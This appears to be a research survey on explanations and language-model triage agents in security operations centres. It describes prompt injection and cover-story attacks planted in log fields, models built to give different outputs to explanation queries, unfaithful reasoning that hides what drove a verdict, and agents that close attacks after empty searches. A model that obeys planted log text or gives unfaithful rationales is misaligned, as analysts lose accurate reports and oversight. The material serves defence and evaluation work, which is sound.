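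Monitoring a model's accuracy is a poor way to detect manipulation of its explanations. One of Mia and Pritom's manipulations lowered an intrusion detector's F-measure from 82% to 77%, which an engineer might notice, but the scores on the other datasets hardly changed.

Reference data allows a more specific check, which compares the model's scores on that data with its scores on a random sample of the original training data. A simple version is

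z = (mean score on reference data − mean score on training data) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of reference events and s is the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose the training data for the workstation model averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 100 reference events average 0.09. Then z is 0.04/0.01 = 4, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. The ticket would show the difference too, because the contributions would add up to 0.82 instead of 0.86.

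The check needs the original training data, which a vendor may not share, and the reference data that the tool actually used. A careful manipulator could also keep the average the same while changing individual features. A SOC that runs its own model can avoid most of these problems by drawing the reference sample itself and signing it.

Mia and Pritom count this as one of only two reliable defences among the six cases they studied. The other is to filter out unrealistic inputs, because a model designed to mislead can detect the impossible events that LIME and SHAP use as queries and return different outputs for them. Baniecki and Biecek describe several versions of this filtering that worked in experiments, largely on credit and crime data. For network traffic, it requires writing and maintaining rules for each protocol, as El-Mahmoud and colleagues did.

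Contaminated training data is harder to deal with. *NLLog* (2026), which describes a detector that rewrites logs as sentences, suggests freezing the word statistics from a period known to be clean, so that retraining on later, contaminated data can't change them. Frozen statistics gradually go out of date, and they don't help if an attacker can alter the logs. Baniecki and Biecek found no defence that clearly addressed the problem for models with planted triggers.

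### Comparing explanations

If an attacker targets one explanation method, a second might expose the manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek cite an image experiment in which the average of several methods stayed close to the original explanation after someone had manipulated one of them. But they cite evidence that a manipulation aimed at one gradient-based method can fool others of the same type. Mia and Pritom used LIME and another version of SHAP to check one manipulation of SHAP, and both gave results similar to those of the version under attack.

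Comparing explanations from different methods also produces too many false alarms. Fan and colleagues' five methods disagreed widely without any tampering, so an analyst who treated disagreement as a sign of tampering would suspect it constantly.

To check whether an explanation method has been altered, engineers can save its explanations of 200 old alerts and regenerate them each week with the same model, settings and random seed. Any difference beyond rounding means the pipeline has changed, whether through tampering or an ordinary software update. Regenerating the explanations takes about a minute with Integrated Gradients. The check will miss a planted trigger unless one of the 200 alerts contains it.

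### Treating log text as untrusted

An attacker chooses much of what a security log records, including web addresses, file names and attempted usernames. When a language model reads the log to write a rationale, it reads the attacker's words alongside its own instructions. Planting text that the model may treat as instructions is called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in 2025, argues that such attacks may never be fully preventable, because language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

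*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) compared simple defences on synthetic logs, using GPT-4o mini, a small older model. The table shows how often planted text succeeded, averaged over four types of text.

| Defence | Classifying a log | Summarising it | Recommending a response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 27% |
| Mark log fields as untrusted data | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17% |
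| Mark fields and filter suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13% |
| Mark fields and allow only fixed answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

Marking the fields takes almost no extra work and produced most of the improvement for classification. Restricting the answers helped more with summaries, but it removes the free text that makes a written rationale useful.

Planted text affected the model's summaries more than its verdicts. In the worst case, the summaries left out the attack, played it down or advised no action for 96% of malicious logs, yet the model almost never labelled those logs harmless. A SOC that checked only the verdicts would have missed nearly all of these failures.

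Filters are a weak defence on their own. *LogJack* (2026) tested products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with an open-source classifier, and found that cloud log formatting defeated all input-side detection. David C warns against blocking known phrases, since an attacker can always reword them.

Newer models resist crude instructions well but can still be misled by plausible lies. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a very large technology company and told the triage model to treat every log field as untrusted. Fixed text worded like instructions changed one of a small Gemini model's verdicts and none of Gemini 4's. A simulated attacker who could see the verdicts and try again used cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance. Within eight attempts, the small model closed 56% of the attacks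 it would otherwise have kept open. Gemini 4 closed 17% within four attempts, though that is only about four cases.

Marking a cover story as data doesn't help, because it contains no instructions for the model to ignore. Someone has to check the claim against a record that the attacker can't edit. If a log describes the workstation's traffic as an approved backup, for example, they should check it against IT's own list of backup services. Canale's results support giving the model such records. The small model's triage kept 30% of attacks when it had the company's tables of people, devices and services, and 21% when it didn't.

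#### Limiting what the model can decide

The stronger defence is a fixed rule outside the model. Canale allowed the model to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. The rule reduced the attacker's success rate from 56% to 30% with the small model and from 17% to 8% with Gemini 4.

In Canale's complete system, the riskiest alerts go to analysts without passing through the model. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further simulations, it missed four attacks. The confidence rule added 2.5 false alarms a day in the first three periods and kept four attacks from being missed. The simulated logs were unusually complete, so results in a real SOC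 would probably be worse.

Fixed rules can also restrict what a model does with its tools, but the drawbacks may be large. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), one such defence limited the attack success rate to 2.6%, even when the attacker adapted to it. However, it needed about 15 times as many model calls. On office tasks, the share of work completed fell from 56% to 29%, although no attack on those tasks had succeeded without the defence.

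*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) instead separated the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts. Of 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single combined agent, 0.31% still worked. This separation protects against unauthorised actions, such as disabling an account, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true, because the component that reads the attacker's text may still write a misleading summary.

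### What explanations disclose

An attacker can also use a good explanation to avoid detection. The counterfactual for the simplified workstation model shows an analyst how close the decision was, but an attacker who saw it would learn how much data to send next time.

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of information leaks through explanations. Explanations can make a model much easier to copy. For one digit-recognition network, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 that returned only labels. Explanations can also reveal whether a record was in the training data. In one medical experiment, adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of such guesses from 58% to 77%. Explanations can also reveal details of the event being explained. In a linear model, a reader who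 knows the weights and baseline can work out a feature's original value from its attribution, so a ticket may still contain sensitive data after the raw logs are removed.

These are laboratory results, mostly on images and general tabular data. Outsiders can't normally request explanations from a SOC's internal model. The risk is greater for a public file scanner, or for a mail filter that tells senders why it blocked a message. Turning off explanations in these systems is only a partial remedy, because an attacker who can see the model's scores can run an explanation method on them.

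| Defence | Evidence | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to explanations and delete old ones | A proposal, without a test | Authorised readers can still pass them on |
| Limit and log requests | Partial; raises the cost of copying | Some copying needs few requests, and an attacker can use several accounts |
| Clip, mask or add noise to attributions | Cut leaks about training records by 46.5% to 95% in one image study | A simple version in another study changed the success of copying by less than one percentage point |
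| Train with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record | Proof and experiments | Can reduce accuracy and explanation quality; doesn't protect the model or the event |

For most SOCs, it is sensible to show detailed explanations only to staff. Analysts can already read the raw logs, so hiding attributions from them protects little and makes wrong verdicts harder to catch. They need the real feature names and values. Adding noise to explanations would also make them less stable. Grouping features, for example into a single line for traffic volume, is a better compromise because it discloses less about the model and makes explanations steadier. Engineers need the full attributions and counterfactuals. Customers, suppliers and blocked senders can receive a general reason, such as "suspicious destination", without scores or thresholds, although this makes it harder for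 an honest sender to dispute a mistake.

### Testing before release

A test with a fixed list of hostile phrases can give false reassurance. Canale's fixed text changed at most one verdict per model, while the adaptive attacker defeated the small model in more than half of the remaining cases. Testers should therefore be able to see the output and try again, up to a set number of attempts.

The test also has to use the model that the SOC will deploy. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, which predicted that plain commands would cause 92% of malicious logs to be classified as harmless, but the real model classified none of them that way. The test is worth repeating whenever a vendor changes the model.

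Canale's model calls cost at most $0.009 each, or $9 per 1,000, so staff time is likely to be the main expense. Tests of numerical explanations can take longer. One of Mia and Pritom's outsider methods needed up to 22 hours for 50 samples, so a team without a specific reason to worry could leave it until last.

Testers should count the attacks left with no open alert, as well as the alerts the model wrongly closes. In Canale's first three simulations of the complete system, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Testers should also read the rationales for alerts that stayed open, since planted text can make the model leave the attack out of its summary without changing its verdict.

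## Checking reasons written by language models

A written rationale can mislead an analyst even when no attacker is involved. Engineers can recompute an attribution from the model's scores, but they have no formula for recomputing a sentence such as "this looks like a scheduled backup". The language model generates that sentence word by word, usually along with the verdict. An analyst can check the sentence's claims about the logs, but it is much harder to find out whether the sentence describes how the model reached its verdict.

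### How an agent investigates an alert

An alert-triage agent is a language model connected to search tools. Software gives the model the alert, some instructions and a list of searches it can request. When the model requests one, such as all connections from the accounts workstation in the past hour, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input. This continues until the model produces a verdict and a rationale, or runs out of searches. Banstola and colleagues limited their assistant to read-only lookups, so a failed run wasted an investigation but did no other damage.

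A language model's verdict may depend on something its stated reasons leave out, such as a line in the instructions about how common false alarms are. The model may also settle on a verdict early and then generate reasons that fit it.

Training can encourage reasons of this second kind. In *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate 10 to 15 steps explaining the classification of each training alert. An algorithm kept the three to five steps that most affected that model's prediction, and the researchers trained smaller triage models on the result. These models generate their bullet points before their verdict, so the verdict could depend on them. But the algorithm measured the steps' effect on the model that prepared the data, not on the smaller models a SOC would run, so an auditor can read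 the reasons but can't tell from this measurement whether they affected the verdict.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) separates two properties of a model's written reasoning. The reasoning is sufficient if it contains the information needed to reach the answer, and necessary if the model uses it to get there. Reasons invented after the model has reached its answer can be sufficient without being necessary. For example, "Large transfers at regular intervals to a three-day-old domain" would justify escalating the workstation's alert whether or not the model relied on it.

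In a common experiment, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. It also cites evidence that models can keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But two 2025 studies it cites found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that has to combine five searches probably needs its intermediate text more than one that recognises a familiar login alert.

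*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on judging the sentiment of film reviews and solving school mathematics problems. In the general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the reasoning steps were necessary for the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 54% on mathematics. Grok-4's figure on sentiment was lower with its reasoning mode on (1.4%) than with it off, so a long visible chain of reasoning doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. A low figure may also mean only that the problem was easy and didn't need every step. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested, and neither task resembles reading logs. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews the methods for measuring faithfulness, notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a SOC can't assume that a published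 figure applies to its own use.

A model's reasoning can also describe what it did without revealing that it departed from its instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where models had to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of one Claude model's reasoning traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o mainly failed by departing from the source without mentioning it. Someone who read the Claude traces without the original instruction would see only responsible-looking reasoning, so analysts have good reason to save the agent's instructions with each ticket.

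*Position* (2026) describes a way for engineers to test a stated reason: change the factor given as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose the rationale for the workstation alert gives the domain's age as the deciding factor. The engineers change the age to ten years in a copy of the records and run the agent 20 times. If it still escalates 19 times, the domain's age wasn't decisive, at least not alone. As with deletion tests on attributions, another clue could have taken its place. This test is practical for a few dozen alerts before release, but too slow for a live queue. An analyst on shift is better off checking the rationale's claims against the evidence.

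### What "no malicious connections found" can mean

Suppose the accounts workstation is infected, and the agent closes the alert with this rationale: "Searched the web proxy log for this workstation. No malicious connections found. Probably a scheduled backup." The proxy, which handles the workstation's web traffic, had stopped sending its log to the SIEM an hour earlier. The search ran without an error and returned nothing because the SIEM had no proxy log entries for that hour.

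| Check | Result here | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the cited facts in the logs? | Yes, the search did return no malicious connections | Software, by matching each claim to a saved search result |
| Do the facts support the verdict? | No, an empty log fits an attack as well as a backup | An analyst or a separate model |
| Did the agent seek enough evidence? | No, it never tried the firewall or the workstation's own logs | Software, from a list of required sources for each alert type |
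| Does a repeated run agree? | Yes, because every run meets the same gap | Software |

An analyst who checked only the facts, or only whether the agent was consistent, would have accepted the rationale. But the detector flagged the workstation for repeatedly connecting to an outside server, so a log with no connections at all contradicts the alert. The rationale can contain the same sentence whether the search examined 3,000 connections and found none malicious or had no records to examine. The search tool should therefore report how many records it examined as well as how many matched. It can also run a control search for any record from the same machine, log and hour. If that search also finds nothing, the rationale should state that the log was unavailable.

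Bayes' rule shows how much the difference matters:

P(attack | nothing found) = P(attack) × P(nothing found | attack) / P(nothing found)

Suppose the chance of an attack was 20% before the search, a working proxy log would reveal 95% of such attacks, and harmless traffic never produces a match. If the log was working, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80), or about 1.2%. If the log was missing, the chance remains 20%. If nobody knows whether the log was working, but it is down 10% of the time, the chance is about 3.5%, nearly three times the 1.2% that the rationale implies.

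Logs can be missing for ordinary reasons. Li and colleagues describe file events that a SOC's software had wrongly filtered out or merged, virtual and external devices whose logs nobody collected, and evidence that attackers had deleted. Analysts often worked around the gaps by inspecting command lines and file paths.

An agent may not adapt when some logs are missing. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a 2019 intrusion in which a web server process created a file called error2.aspx. The server's own logs were enough to prove this. When an agent had all the logs, it searched the server and found the proof. When the researchers removed the network logs, the agent queried a web-access log that was no longer available and never found the proof, although the records it needed were still there.

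### Whether the cited facts are in the logs

*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest collection of analysts' complaints about machine-written incident reports. The researchers recruited 18 analysts at Google and used 50 real incidents. In one experiment, analysts compared the original human summary of an incident with one by Gemini 1.5 Flash and explained their preference. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They complained of inaccuracies in the model's summary 89 times (42%) and of missing details 73 times (35%).

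The inaccuracies are the more worrying result because some could have misled a reader about the danger. One summary implied that the security software had blocked malware before it ran, when the first stage had run. Analysts found factual errors in the human summaries only 9 times (4%), but in 87 comparisons (41%) they praised the model's summary for being more complete than the human one. The instructions probably caused some of the omissions, since they asked for two or three sentences without technical words or dates.

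Kramer and colleagues ran the study between July and December 2024 with a small model that is now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the kinds of error are still worth testing for. Human editing also helped. In 77% of 150 comparisons, two other analysts preferred a model's draft corrected by a colleague over the original human summary. However, the people who wrote the originals did so on real working days and may have had less time.

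Software can do some of this checking. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, split each generated report into individual claims and match them against a structured record of the evidence:

score = number of claims that the evidence supports / number of claims

This score, called faithfulness, measures whether a report agrees with the evidence, not whether it describes what the model used. In a simulated company network, the average score was 0.68 for a plain language model and 0.92 for DeepFaith, so the share of unsupported claims fell from 0.32 to 0.08. DeepFaith organises the evidence before passing it to the model, instructs the model to use nothing else, and regenerates any report that scores below 0.8. Without regeneration, the score was still 0.86. The main tests used LLaMA-2-13B, an old model, but a newer one less than a third of its size scored 0.89.

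The 0.8 threshold is too lenient for closing alerts. In the paper's own example, a report passes with 0.83, so about one claim in six has no support. If that claim is "no data left the network", support for the other five does little to justify closing the alert. Requiring support for every claim on which the verdict depends would be safer. Another problem is that DeepFaith's "evidence" consists of the outputs of other models, such as an estimate of the attack's stage, so a report can match it perfectly and still be wrong about what happened.

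A citation helps only if the analyst can trace it to its source. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied logs from an agent that made simulated bank transfers and cited its sources with labels such as "in-3". They asked a Claude Sonnet model which record each label referred to, but withheld the table linking labels to records. In 28 cases the answer depended on that table, so the model should have replied that the evidence was insufficient. It named a source in 26 of them, and 22 of those guesses were right. A test that checked only whether answers were correct would have counted those 22 guesses as successes. The SOC should save the table with the ticket, because without it a later investigator can't tell a correct guess from a supported finding.

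### Whether the facts support the verdict

One summary in the Google study correctly stated that the team had closed a ticket, but it said the reason was that no action was needed. The closing note gave the reason as a lack of supporting data. If the same machine raised another alert, an analyst would respond very differently depending on whether the team had found no problem or had lacked the data to tell.

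*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which uses language models to review SOC reports, includes an example of this kind of error. A report dismissed an alert as a false alarm partly because the affected product was "not in use", but it didn't give details of the systems involved or explain how the unusual traffic that triggered the alert fitted normal business activity. For any closed ticket, a reviewer can check whether there is evidence for the harmless explanation and whether that explanation accounts for what triggered the alert.

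A model's reasons can also be true without justifying an escalation. In an example from Tsegai and colleagues, an agent reviewing a harmless alert found seven successful logins to one email account from one internal address within three minutes, and classified them as an attack with 95% confidence. A second model flagged that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same.

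Fixed rules can enforce this check when the requirements are clear in advance. *PRIME* (2026) describes a system that prevents an agent from reporting a conclusion until the required checks have justified it. On 480 test tasks with four models, the system reported no unsupported conclusions. The guarantee depends on correct rules and on knowing where to look, so the approach suits questions like "does this vulnerability report contain the required fields?" better than open-ended investigations.

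### Whether the agent looked hard enough

Tsegai and colleagues tested the whole process, from alert to verdict, with the ALERT-BENCH benchmark. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company, including a multi-stage attack, through a working SIEM. An agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. They tested five approaches, all using GPT-4.1, and ran each one once on every alert.

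| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result, up to five | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) |
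| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) |

The simplest approach did best and used the fewest tokens (the units of text that determine the cost), at about 5,100 per alert. Chain-of-Verification did worst and used about 33,400.

The agents treated empty searches as a reason to close alerts. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Across the five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were related to the attack, about the same share as in the whole sample (18.0%).

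Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected, so a written claim that the conclusion was double-checked is no reason to trust a rationale more. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine's new errors were mainly false alarms, while Chain-of-Verification mainly dismissed attacks it had already caught. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model reinterpreted the old records without finding new ones.

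The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a closed alert may not be checked again. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one.

Newer models search better, but their reports still leave out evidence. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models on reconstructed intrusions and counted the attacker's actions that the available logs could prove. On average, the agents found enough evidence for 44.3% of these actions but cited enough for only 25.0%. With all logs available, GPT-6 Astra found enough for 80.3%. Most actions needed at least two records to prove, such as one linking a file to a process number and another linking that number to a program, so a report that cites only one of them doesn't prove the action.

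Removing all logs except those from individual machines only slightly reduced the share of provable actions that the reports supported, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But the reports lost support for 35.5% of the actions they had previously covered, even though the remaining logs could still prove them. Support for other actions offset most of this loss. A SOC that changes its log collection should therefore retest the agent on individual cases, even if its overall score stays the same.

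### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues used these results to design AIDA, which divides an investigation among three language-model roles. The Strategist chooses the searches and must propose a verdict and cite evidence for it. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. The Judge then decides the verdict or requests another round of searches. Ordinary software runs the searches and records whether each one succeeded, found nothing or failed. The Judge can close an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing it.

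On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the five other approaches. AIDA escalated 95 more alerts than Direct-Prompt, but 84 of them were related to the attack. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert.

The Adversary's challenges and the Judge's decisions don't seem to explain the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but each time it corrected a false alarm. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone missed four, the same number as the full system. The full system cut false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as many tokens. Removing only the Judge, so that the Adversary decided, raised false alarms to nine.

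Much of the improvement probably comes from how the Strategist works. Its instructions warn that a closed alert may get no further review, that an empty search doesn't show an alert is harmless, and that for scanning activity, the alert's own content may be the only evidence. A SOC could try such instructions before paying for three roles.

That advice suits this test especially well. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of reconnaissance, probing a website for hidden directories and for WordPress weaknesses. AIDA missed three of those. It also missed four of the other five: all three alerts about scanning for network services, and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate, but the overall miss rate of 3.1% is essentially a result for web scanning. The researchers had also tuned the instructions on 170 other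 alerts from the same scenario.

In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once, found only the original alert, and closed it. The Adversary and the Judge agreed because they had the same incomplete evidence. AIDA's performance also depends heavily on the underlying model. In the smaller test, its F-measure was 0.952 with Qwen3.5 9B and 0.098 with Llama 3.1 8B.

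AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. Attacks are far rarer in a real queue, so at that rate most of its escalations would be false alarms.

### When the model trusts its tools too much

A search that finds nothing is reassuring, and models seem to check reassuring information less closely than warnings. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* by giving eleven model configurations notes from a code-analysis tool and asking whether each piece of code was vulnerable. Some of the notes were either false assurances, which claimed that the code contained a safety check it lacked, or false alarms, which claimed that an existing check was missing.

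False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers explicitly asked it to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of false alarms and 76% of false assurances, so it could detect most false assurances but usually hadn't checked them.

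Telling the model to be careful was unreliable. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first experiment, but on new code the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. Checking the claims in a separate step, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the assurances were false, without reducing it when they were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

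These experiments used source code, and the model had the evidence it needed to refute a false note. In alert triage, that evidence may be in a log the agent hasn't searched. The result still suggests that a separate step should verify claims such as "no malicious connections found" or "approved backup service" against their source before a model uses them as grounds for closing an alert. This step would also help with false reassurances that an attacker has planted in a log.

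### Whether a repeated run agrees

Language models can give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to prevent it. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers ran several tools that look for malicious add-ons for AI agents three times each. Overall accuracy was usually stable, but on one collection of add-ons, two tools changed their verdicts on 57.4% and 64.3% of the items. Analysts can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure about whether a particular ticket would get the same verdict on a second run.

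Disagreement between runs is a good reason to involve an analyst, but a majority vote discards that information. Self-Consistency took a majority vote of three runs and missed more attacks than a single run of Direct-Prompt. A rule that escalated an alert whenever any of Tsegai and colleagues' five approaches did so would have missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with 91 for the best single approach, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms.

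A SOC can limit the number of extra runs by repeating an investigation, perhaps three times, only when the first run closes the alert. It can then send the alert to an analyst unless every run closes it. It should also compare the rationales. If one run attributes the workstation's traffic to a backup and another to a software update, the matching verdicts are weak evidence, because at least one explanation is wrong.

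## Measuring what explanations do to analysts' decisions

An explanation affects security only through the analyst who reads it, so to measure its effect, researchers have to give analysts alerts with known answers and compare their decisions with and without the explanation. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes such studies as rare in security, so much of the evidence comes from members of the public doing other tasks.

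### Why trust ratings are a poor measure

People can rate the reasons for a wrong answer as highly as the reasons for a right one. This limits what we can learn from asking people what they think of an explanation, which is the easiest way to evaluate it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. The table shows the results for answers without links to sources.

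| Model's answer | Explanation | Rating of the justification (1–7) | Participants who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 2.58 | 67.2% |
| Right | Yes | 5.52 | 78.2% |
| Wrong | No | 2.81 | 78.2% |
| Wrong | Yes | 5.51 | 82.8% |

Explanations roughly doubled the ratings whether the answer was right or wrong, and agreement rose in both cases. A team that collected only the ratings would have called the explanations a success. (The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why the wrong answers attracted more agreement.)

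People's own accounts of how much they rely on a system also predict their behaviour poorly. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with an AI system's help and could open the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a thesis that reprints this study, reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on the system and how often they followed it, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated an assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 but followed its advice in 61% of final trials.

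Counting how often analysts agree with a system isn't enough to show that they rely on it appropriately. If an agent is right about 95% of alerts and an analyst accepts every verdict, the analyst is also right 95% of the time but misses every attack the agent misses. Under the stricter standard in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), people rely on a system appropriately when they can tell its right advice from its wrong advice and act on the difference. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured reliance from people's behaviour and found that one type of counterfactual explanation increased it. Whether that was an improvement depends on how often the extra reliance was on correct advice.

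The same problem affects fieldwork. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts became more comfortable trusting their assistant the more they shaped its behaviour. The assistant may have improved, or the analysts may have got used to it, and it isn't possible to tell which from their comfort alone.

### Planting wrong verdicts

A direct test gives analysts some verdicts that the researchers know to be wrong, each with a plausible reason. For the infected accounts workstation, the screen might show "not malicious", with a rationale describing a scheduled backup. Some analysts would miss this attack without any help from an AI system, so the researchers also need a control group that sees the same alert without the verdict. The harm is the difference:

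increase in missed attacks = miss rate with the wrong verdict − miss rate without it

A similar comparison for wrong "malicious" verdicts gives the increase in false alarms. Under-reliance is the share of correct verdicts that analysts reject.

Some experiments ask each person to decide first, then show the AI's advice and ask again. This shows who changed a right answer to a wrong one. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some version of this design. But deciding first also makes people less likely to over-rely on the advice, as Liu and Gao note in their review of earlier research. Such a test would therefore probably understate over-reliance in a SOC that shows the verdict and the alert together.

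Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, and figures from the public are a weak guide to what trained analysts will do. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over contradictory information, appears to vary by task, interface and accountability.

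### Microsoft's randomised trial

The strongest evidence from security staff comes from a trial at Microsoft. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 outside analysts to judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. Microsoft's AI agent had already given each email a verdict and a short reason. Each analyst worked through 25 emails, using screenshots, the message text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups.

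| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | Agent's verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Blind | 59 | Flagged emails first | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | Flagged emails first | Shown |

The emails came from a random sample of 93, of which experts judged 11 malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent mistakes for it. Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a reason that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For an email impersonating Microsoft 365, for example, Bono used the reason from a real Microsoft 365 message. Bono also checked that no detail in the false reason obviously conflicted with the email.

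Every queue contained 20 "not malicious" verdicts and five "malicious" ones, with one wrong verdict in each group. Bono told the Aware group that the agent was right for about 95% of "not malicious" verdicts and about 80% of "malicious" ones.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's decision | Aware | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
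| "Malicious", wrong | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
| "Not malicious", correct | Harmless | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Harmless | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. They were also much better than the control group at recognising harmless emails that the agent had correctly cleared. Both results are consistent with analysts habitually accepting the agent's clearances.

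Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect on false alarms. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept these verdicts, and notes that the Aware group spent 53% longer than the control group on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one wrong verdict of each type, so each percentage for wrong verdicts comes from just over 50 decisions. By a rough calculation, the true effect of a wrong "malicious" verdict could range from 13 points fewer false alarms to 25 points more. Wrong clearances were clearly harmful, though the size of their effect is also uncertain, at 12 to 46 points.

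The trial doesn't show how much of the harm came from the written reason, because Bono changed the verdict and the reason together and no group saw a verdict alone. The verdict was on the main screen, while the reason was in a separate text file that analysts could leave unopened. The Aware group also knew that 95% of clearances were correct, and saw the wrongly cleared email after five flagged ones, whereas the control group saw it at a random point. The Blind group could help separate the effect of the order, but Bono breaks down results by type of verdict only for the Aware and control groups.

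#### Productivity

Bono's headline result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this by comparing unaided analysts who read every email with assisted analysts who read only the emails the agent flags, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes. If 20% of emails are malicious and 80% of the agent's flags are correct, the result falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from the shorter queue and 17% from showing analysts the agent's verdicts and reasons.

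The measure also leaves out the attacks that the agent clears:

attacks found per minute = (share of flags that are correct × share of those that analysts confirm) / average minutes per flagged email

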